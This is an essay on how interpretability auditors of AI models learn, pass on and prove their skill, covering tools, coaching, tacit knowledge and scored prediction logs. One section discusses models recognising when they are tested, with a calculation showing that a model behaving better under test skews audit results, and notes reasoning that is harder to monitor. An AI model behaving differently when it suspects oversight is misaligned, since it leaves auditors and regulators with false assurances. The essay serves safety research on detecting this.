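In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual measures of similarity between networks tend to rise as the networks get deeper or wider, even if they aren't becoming more alike. To correct for this, they calculated the scores they would get from shuffled data, since shuffling removes any real correspondence between the two models. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared after the correction. The models still matched to a significant degree on which items are close neighbours, but not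 on how close they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examined those distances more closely. With a generous margin, models still agreed, and larger vision models agreed more than smaller ones. When the similarity of two items had to match across models to within 0.01, agreement fell to about 5 percent.

An auditor can probably expect a new model to place "Paris" near "Rome", but should measure again before reusing an old threshold for counting a feature as active. Both studies compare whole representations, including those of image models, so they don't show how often a particular threshold or steering vector would fail.

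A model's size may also affect its components in ways that auditors could learn to anticipate. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained an image classifier at different sizes, the largest about 300 times the size of the smallest. He reported in an informal October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that people could understand most of the neurons at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger version had separate neurons for many kinds of car. An auditor who had seen this a few times would know not to look for a single car neuron in a large model.

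A general theory might eventually make some of these patterns predictable. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one is already emerging, including laws for how performance improves with scale. But it mainly describes coarse statistics and average cases. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology, and they don't want it to describe everything. An auditor might learn from such a theory how representations change as models grow, but probably not which attention head makes a particular model flatter its users.

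### Habits of experiment

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, makes the stronger claim that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer well to broader work on the safety of advanced AI. In late 2025 the team announced that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to this broader work, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now picks problems that matter for safety and tries the simplest methods first.

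The team's best argument is about confounders, which are unintended differences between two conditions that could explain a result. A researcher designing a patching experiment has to choose two prompts that differ only in what matters, such as the name of a landmark. The team sees little difference between this and editing a prompt to find out why a model did something. For example, the edit that explained Gemma's mistake about randomNum changed only two parameter names in the program.

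The team's main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers steered the model away from recognising tests. They compared activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" with those on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference. One pair of prompts was enough, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda thought that years of work towards complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result.

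A method that fits in one sentence isn't strong evidence of practised skill, since a beginner could copy it. The skill may lie in thinking to try it, or in checking whether the model's behaviour changed because it no longer recognised the test or because the steering had some other effect. The team calls this check a core difficulty. Nanda also says researchers have a lot of experience with the pitfalls of such investigations. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much the experience helps.

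The team admits that a scientific mindset is not unique to interpretability. To test whether work on model internals adds anything, someone could give experienced interpretability researchers and experimental psychologists the same few days with an unfamiliar model. Both groups would explain some of its odd behaviours and predict which prompt edits would stop them. If the psychologists did equally well, the useful habits would come from experimental training in general.

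### Tools that change within a year

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because neurons seemed hard to read. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't come up with any hypothesis. The new tool produced features that were easier to describe, but a single autoencoder could have millions of them. People couldn't read that many by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* had language models write the descriptions.

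By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda still thought they were good for suggesting unexpected explanations. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, steering vectors and simple classifiers worked better. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

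In the autumn of 2026, several researchers went back to studying neurons. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job. That figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis. In a companion paper from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also conclude that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

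Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that neurons had looked so confusing partly because researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire and neglected what it adds to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron contributes the word "John" on two prompts that have little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

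Cammarata also takes back a standard example of superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run out of room. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image classifier in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and that this was the only such circuit they ever saw.

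If Cammarata is right, many people, including the two who found it, had a false case in their repertoire for years. To correct it, someone had to go back and check what the later neurons did with the signal. Reading more sparse autoencoder features couldn't have corrected it, because people had turned to those features on the assumption that neurons were tangled.

Newer tools can become outdated even faster. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which shows the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It estimates how small changes to an activation would affect what comes later, averaged over many token positions. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that some of those positions add a lot of noise, and describes a replacement, the J++ lens, that mostly discards them. An auditor who had spent the summer learning to recognise that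 noise would have less use for the skill by autumn. By November there were so many of these tools that mischief (2026) wrote a guide to them, *the logit lens zoo*, with a family tree.

An auditor's sense of how tools fail probably lasts longer if it isn't tied too closely to one tool. For example, an auditor who has learned that the passages that activate a neuron may not show what it does can ask whether the same is true of a sparse autoencoder feature. Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with random directions in activation space, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for BERT in 2021, and that check is still useful on much larger models with different tools. But an impression that a particular display "usually works" may hold only for the models the auditor practised on, especially since the success of AuditBench's tools depended on how the trainers had planted a behaviour.

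### Reading descriptions instead of activations

Many auditors may soon spend less time with numbers and token lists, because some tools now describe activations in sentences. An early example, *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Nobody had a set of activations with correct descriptions, so its developers generated approximate descriptions for training.

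Natural-language autoencoders don't need such descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One copy, V, turns an activation h into a written description V(h). The other, R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for making

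R(V(h)) ≈ h

because, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, researchers don't know what an activation really encodes and so can't check a description directly.

A description can pass this test and still mislead a reader. If V wrote "harbour" whenever an activation involved deception, R could learn the code and recover the activation perfectly, but an auditor would think the activation was about boats. This is less likely than it sounds, since both copies start from a model that already uses "harbour" in its ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but they say that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

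Even good test results may not show that such a tool reads the target model's activations. Barez and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues showing that some standard tests can be solved without access to those activations. A tool could do well on those tests by making sensible guesses.

An auditor can read these descriptions without much training, so there may be less to learn by hand. Polanyi's blindfolded person had to poke at things to learn what the jerks of the stick meant, but an auditor who reads "the model suspects a test" already knows what the words mean. The auditor can still learn which layer and token to ask about, and which kinds of statement in the tool's output tend to be made up. They could also experiment on the tool, for instance by patching the "Eiffel Tower" activation into the Colosseum prompt and checking whether the description changes from Rome to Paris when the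 model's answer does. If the description changes but the answer doesn't, the tool is describing something the model isn't using there.

These tools have also changed what interpretability teams try to do. Lindsey reports that over the past year, Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of breaking models into components and explaining how these produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months. Some of Anthropic's monitors are already based on tools that put activations into words, although the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

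When Lindsey's team investigates an incident, it often has to find out what the model was "thinking" or which parts of its situation caused its behavior. An investigator can answer the second question by changing the situation and running the model again, without identifying any attention heads. At least for that job, this makes experimental habits more valuable and an inventory of components less useful. Renewed study of neurons could reverse the trend, but Cammarata expects researchers to run those experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing much of the work people once did by hand.

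### Material that can recognise a test

A board that holds under a load in the workshop may fail in a damp house, but it doesn't perform better because someone is testing it. Schön's designers could be wrong about their materials, but they didn't have to consider whether testing itself changed how the materials behaved.

Auditors increasingly have to consider whether a model knows it is being tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, natural-language autoencoders pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings from that audit with independent methods. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that this model knew when it was being tested. Reading what a model writes may not be enough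 to detect this. According to Lindsey, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A small calculation shows how this could distort what an auditor learns. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of conversations when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 80 percent of test conversations and in 10 percent of real ones. The rates of misbehaviour are then

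- in tests: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%
- in real use: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

Running more tests would make the auditor's figure of 2.8 percent more precise, but the estimate would still be wrong, because the rate in real use is 9.1 percent. Suppose the next model behaves in the same way but recognises 98 percent of tests. Its rate in tests falls to about 1.2 percent, while its rate in real use stays the same. An auditor who had learned to trust these tests on the old model would conclude that the new one was safer.

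An auditor's beliefs about components could be wrong in the same way. Suppose a direction is active whenever a model refuses a harmful request, and removing it makes the model comply. The auditor may think the direction represents harm when it represents suspicion of a test, in which case it might be inactive for the same request in real use. The auditor could check by writing the request in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and comparing how active the direction is in each.

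That comparison works only if the auditor knows which signs the model notices. Anthropic has made the scenarios in its testing tool Petri more realistic to reduce these signs, but a scenario that fools one model may not fool the next. Auditors could develop a feel for realistic scenarios and then find, like the shawl-makers, that it applied only to the material they learned on.

Knowledge of narrow mechanisms is less affected by the possibility that models behave differently when tested. A model is unlikely to say that the Colosseum is in Paris just because a prompt looks like a test, so an auditor can still learn from patching experiments on landmarks. The problem is greatest for judgements about hidden aims, on which auditors already get the least feedback.

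Barez and colleagues report that some models can sometimes detect when researchers have injected a concept into their activations, although nobody trained them to. If a steered model changes its behaviour partly because it has detected the steering, the auditor will learn something that doesn't apply to the unsteered model. Unrelated vectors are then a useful control only if the model detects them about as easily as the vector being tested.

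## How the skill is taught and made open to checking

If an auditor's experimental habits last longer than their knowledge of particular components, a newcomer most needs to learn those habits, which are hard to write down. Schön (1987) described the same trouble with his own students in *Educating the Reflective Practitioner*, an address to the American Educational Research Association. For example, he knew how to see interesting patterns in data but could hardly teach it. When he asked himself what he was doing, he didn't know, and his theories about it didn't work very well, so he had to watch himself do it.

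### Learning beside a coach

Schön's remedy was the reflective practicum, which he modelled on design studios and music conservatories. Students learn by doing, alongside other students, in a virtual world where mistakes do little harm. The person in charge is more of a coach than a teacher. The coach demonstrates and describes, the student tries, and the coach can see from the attempt how the student understood the advice. A good coach works on the problem while fitting the advice to the student's particular difficulty and keeping the student from becoming defensive.

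Students can't know at first what they are supposed to be learning. Schön compared them to Meno, who asks Socrates in Plato's dialogue how you can look for something when you don't know what it is. Students have to start designing before they can understand what the coach says about it. Most feel incompetent, and some get angry. One architecture student listened to the critic's tone of voice at the end of term to find out whether anything was really wrong. Six months or a year later, many students could complete their teachers' sentences.

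Schön's best example of coaching comes from a project for schoolteachers in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Jean Bamberger, who helped run it, showed the teachers a videotape of Ricky, a 14-year-old who was trying to build "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" out of bells that looked alike. To find each new bell, Ricky went back and played the tune from the beginning. The teachers blamed this on rote learning, a poor memory for sounds or a lack of basic musical skills. Bamberger then played them the opening of the tune, stopped, and asked them to sing the next note, which none of them could do. They came to see that people go back to the beginning to keep their place in a tune, but they were furious and wouldn't talk to Bamberger during the break.

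The teachers didn't have to take Bamberger's word, because they had just heard themselves fail. Someone coaching auditors could do much the same by asking a trainee to label ten features and then revealing that five came from a network with random weights.

Not all coaching includes a test like that. In an interview with Bennett, Schön says he watches for whether doctoral students have their own "gyroscope", an ability to tell when their work is good, which takes years to develop. He judges it by whether their sense of quality roughly matches his. That is reasonable for designers, whose work has to please people with trained taste. But a trainee auditor could match a senior auditor's judgment by picking up the same mistakes, and completing someone's sentences shows only that two people agree.

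### Lasers that wouldn't work

The sociologist Harry Collins found unusually clear evidence that some scientific skill passes from person to person. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. In an interview (Fetz and Collins), he recalls that everyone whose laser worked had spent time with people who had a working one, while those whose lasers looked right but didn't work had not.

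Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins describes what visitors to a working laboratory had learned about building the laser. It needed a short lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode, because a long lead has too much inductance, which slows a sudden surge of current. The visitors had seen the metal frame that raised the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. Builders who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long.

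The laboratories that arranged visits may also have been keener or better funded, so contact may not explain the whole difference. The pattern should interest an auditor less than how easily someone could have written the missing knowledge down, for instance as "Keep the lead short."

Nobody had written it down because nobody knew it mattered. Collins (2001) includes such cases in tacit knowledge, defined as knowledge that passes by personal contact and that people "cannot" or "have not" set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions.

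Some of an auditor's craft is unwritten. When ten philosophy students tried an early version of PatchLens, two lost confidence in it because stray spaces at the end of their prompts had produced misleading output. An experienced researcher would have known to delete the spaces. Lincroft and colleagues changed the software to handle them, so later users never had to learn to delete them.

Collins later followed a dispute about how long sapphire crystals vibrate. Physicists in Moscow reported that theirs vibrated far longer than Western laboratories could reproduce. Part of their technique was to hang the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact method was too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group finally repeated the measurement in 1999, after its members had visited Moscow and a Moscow physicist had visited Glasgow. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) says the discrepancy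 had fuelled mistrust, and calls the significance of expertise passed on by direct contact "moot".

Laser builders had a great advantage over auditors because a laser either works or doesn't, so a visitor who learned a useless habit would soon have found out. Someone who spends a month with an interpretability team may pick up real skill or an illusion the team shares, and personal contact would pass on either equally well.

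### Beginners with a model's internals

PatchLens lets people work directly with a model's internals without a coach. In their main study, Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned people with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that shows how a transformer is built. The analysis covered 61 of them, who each did a single session of about an hour.

The test afterwards did not establish which group knew more. PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from PatchLens users being 2.78 answers behind to 0.34 ahead, and the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 2.2 answers. One question depended on the word "weights", which the PatchLens lessons don't teach. Without that question, the gap was 0.91 answers out of 12. Nobody took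 a test beforehand, so the scores don't show how much anyone learned.

However, people used the two tools very differently. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The tools' design partly explains the difference. PatchLens shows nothing until someone enters a prompt, and its lessons suggest that learners write their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded.

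The new prompts mostly followed patterns from the lessons. One lesson's prompt refers to a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier, and stops before naming it. The model can only guess, because it has no information about the user beyond the prompt. One person tried the same thing with a favourite kind of pet and with their mother's name. Fourteen people made up their own arithmetic patterns. In Schön's terms, an hour with the tool had given them a small repertoire of questions. Lincroft and colleagues note that although the learners chose the subject matter, the tutorial still supplied the form of the question.

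The PatchLens and Transformer Explainer groups rated their ability to explain the material about equally, at 3.45 and 3.30 out of 5, although the PatchLens group had answered 57 percent of the questions correctly and the Transformer Explainer group 67 percent. PatchLens users rated themselves above their accuracy on six of nine topics, and the other group did so on one. These differences are small and descriptive, but they are what we would expect if handling the internals made people overestimate their understanding.

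The earlier workshop shows where beginners get stuck. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook and then explored their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting. One student wanted to know whether the model plans its rhymes. The student's first "roses are red" prompt produced a common word that didn't rhyme, but after the student revised the prompt, near-rhymes appeared in the middle layers.

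The students could ask a question and write a prompt for it, but they struggled to design an experiment that would support a general answer. One made so many variants that there were too many graphs to look at. Several declined to give a view of the method, or said they trusted it because of their conversations with the facilitators rather than anything in its output, which suggests that this kind of trust also passes through personal contact.

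Philosophy students have plenty of practice at arguments, but these students lacked training in inference from data, and handling the internals didn't provide it. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, found "steward" ranking high for "pilot" after pairs like "king: queen". An obvious control is to reverse the pairs, so that they run from woman to man. If "steward" still appears, it may just be a word that goes with aeroplanes. The student would also need a few dozen occupations, a rule fixed in advance for which words count as stereotyped, and some pattern unrelated to gender for comparison. A coach could teach this in an afternoon, and a textbook on experimental design probably could too.

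Some of the students who had been most confident about explaining how language models work became less confident during the workshop. Lincroft and colleagues consider this a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations. They also cite a 1998 review of learning from computer simulations, which found that unguided exploration reliably does worse than guided exploration.

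### Writing the prediction down first

Researchers who train newcomers to interpretability recommend keeping a log and writing down expectations before running an experiment. After a small project, they suggest spending at least an hour on a post-mortem of what worked, what didn't and what the newcomer would do differently. They also advise newcomers to guess a mentor's answer and reasons before asking which of two experiments to run, and if they guess wrong, to find out what the mentor knew that they didn't.

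*Research Taste Exercises* includes an exercise that needs no mentor. A researcher has far more ideas than time, so other people will eventually publish some of those ideas, and the researcher can compare the results with their own predictions. This feedback is better than a mentor's in one respect, since someone who gets very good at predicting a mentor may only have learned what the mentor thinks. In the same note, Olah tells readers to ask how their research community's taste has been wrong in the last few years.

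A log has to include failures if it is to be used to judge a researcher's accuracy. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda suggests keeping a document of particularly interesting results, which helps a researcher spot connections. That document would be useless for judging accuracy because it leaves out dull results and wrong guesses.

An entry in an auditor's log might look like this one, which is invented.

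| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model praises weak essays |
| Experiment | Replace the output of head 12 in layer 31 with its average, on 40 essays not used before |
| Prediction | The model will praise fewer than 20 of the 40 |
| Probability | 70% |
| Reason | The head is most active on the words "my essay" |
| Baseline | 25%, since 10 of the last 40 removals stopped the behaviour under study |
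| Result | The model praised 34 of the 40, so the prediction was false |

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. For one prediction it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability, and o is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The auditor scores (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49, while the baseline scores (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625. If the prediction had come true, the auditor would have scored 0.09 and the baseline 0.5625.

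Exaggerating or hedging doesn't help on average. If the real chance is q, someone who states p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. The best policy is therefore to state the probability you believe.

One entry proves very little, so suppose the auditor makes forty such predictions, each about removing a single component. For twelve components, they give a 70 percent chance that removal will stop the behaviour, and it does in seven cases. For the other twenty-eight, they give a 10 percent chance, and removal stops the behaviour in three. The auditor's average score is 0.144, about 23 percent better than the baseline of 0.1875 from predicting 25 percent every time.

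Suppose the auditor had said 95 percent instead of 70 about the same twelve components. They would have been right about just as many, but overconfidence would have removed nearly all of their advantage over the baseline, leaving an average score of 0.180, only 4 percent better. A count of right and wrong answers would not have shown this loss. Even with this scoring, forty cases are too few to rule out luck.

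The best evidence that such habits improve judgement comes from political forecasting. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, analysed four years of tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events. Some, chosen at random, received less than an hour of training, which included using base rates and carrying out post-mortems. Their Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than those of untrained forecasters. But everyone's predictions were scored, so the trial doesn't show what the scoring itself contributed. It also doesn't show which part of the training helped. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with auditors.

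### When an agent does the probing

Schön came across an early form of AI assistance at MIT. Besides Growltiger, the program in which students loaded bridges and watched them bend, MIT had McCavity, an intelligent tutor that could identify and correct a student's weaknesses in statics. The students found it boring and, according to Schön and Bennett, used their ingenuity to get homework answers out of it.

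Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the effect of this sort of shortcut in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster either. Those who asked it to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, but the engineers chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in how they learn.

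Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students who practised without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without chatbots. Another version of the chatbot, which gave teacher-designed hints without giving away the answers, largely avoided this harm.

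Auditors increasingly leave the probing to agents. If auditors learn from surprises, as Schön thought, they miss most of their chances to learn when an agent runs two hundred patches and returns a summary. The debugging result is the most worrying for auditors, because most of their job is finding out why something didn't behave as expected.

The comparison calls for caution because the engineers and students were beginners at what they were learning, and both studies were short and tested people without their assistants. An auditor who will always have an agent may not need to patch a model unaided, but does need to notice when the agent has got something wrong.

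That is difficult even for specialists. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use an AI agent to analyse their own images of tissue. The biologists valued its help, but eight had trouble following what it was doing, and one stopped it for that reason. None of the agent's 75 visualisations was interactive, and four biologists opened their data in a separate viewer to check it properly. They could do so because they already knew their tissue and how to look at it. The study didn't measure whether the biologists gained or lost skill, or test how someone who had only ever worked through the agent would have managed.

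An auditor who writes down a prediction before the agent starts would at least have a chance to notice an unexpected result, but this isn't complete protection. Hugie and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when these agreed with their own initial mistakes. An auditor could likewise take an agent's wrong answer as confirmation of a wrong hunch. It would be sensible for trainees to run some experiments by hand and to check a random sample of the agent's raw outputs, including those that matched their predictions.

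### What an outsider can check

In *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön granted that what a practitioner learns in this way is compelling only to people who share the practitioner's commitments, meaning their standards of what is good and their general theory of the work. Architects can accept this limit because clients choose an architect whose taste they like. An auditor, however, may have to convince a company that wants to release its model, or a regulator who has never looked at a model's activations. These people don't share the auditor's commitments, and some would benefit if the auditor were wrong.

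*How I Think About My Research Process* similarly distinguishes convincing yourself of a hypothesis from writing it up. Writing it up is harder because the reader is more sceptical and the researcher has to make all the key evidence clear to someone who wasn't there. The researcher also has to look for other explanations and run experiments that would distinguish between them. Researchers often notice holes in their case only at this stage.

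A scored record can also persuade outsiders. They don't need to understand a hunch if they can see how often such hunches have been right, and anyone can check a Brier score. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug-sniffing dog's good performance in a certification or training programme can be reason enough to trust its alert, though the dog can't explain what it smelled. The court preferred controlled tests to field records, because nobody in the field finds out about the drugs a dog missed, and an alert that leads to nothing may have been a response to a lingering smell. Audits of deployed models have the same gaps.

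But the alert only justifies a search. To convict someone, the prosecution needs the drugs. I think auditors' hunches deserve about the same standing.

 

A researcher's record also supports only the kind of judgement it contains. Two hundred good predictions about ablations are a reason to trust the researcher's next prediction about an ablation, but little reason to trust their verdict that a model conceals an aim, because the record contains no verdicts of that kind. Even a relevant record shows only how often the researcher has been right. A developer who has to retrain a model needs to know what to fix, and can't contest a verdict that rests only on a feeling.

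The auditor shouldn't be the only one keeping the log, either, because they could choose easy questions or delete embarrassing entries. Outsiders could set the questions by giving the auditor a batch of models, some with planted behaviours and some without, and collecting the auditor's probabilities before revealing the answers. This would be a fair test of how well the auditor does on planted behaviours, though those may not resemble real ones.

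The sapphire dispute shows the risk of relying on reputation, whether to accept a claim or to reject it. The Moscow physicists were right, but Western laboratories disbelieved them for years because nobody else could get the same result. Settling the matter took an exchange of visits, and a regulator can't spend months in every auditor's laboratory. If a hunch leads the auditor to a prompt that makes the model misbehave, or to a patch that a hostile team can rerun, outsiders no longer have to trust the hunch. Otherwise, the auditor can still report it as a hunch, along with its probability and the record of similar hunches.
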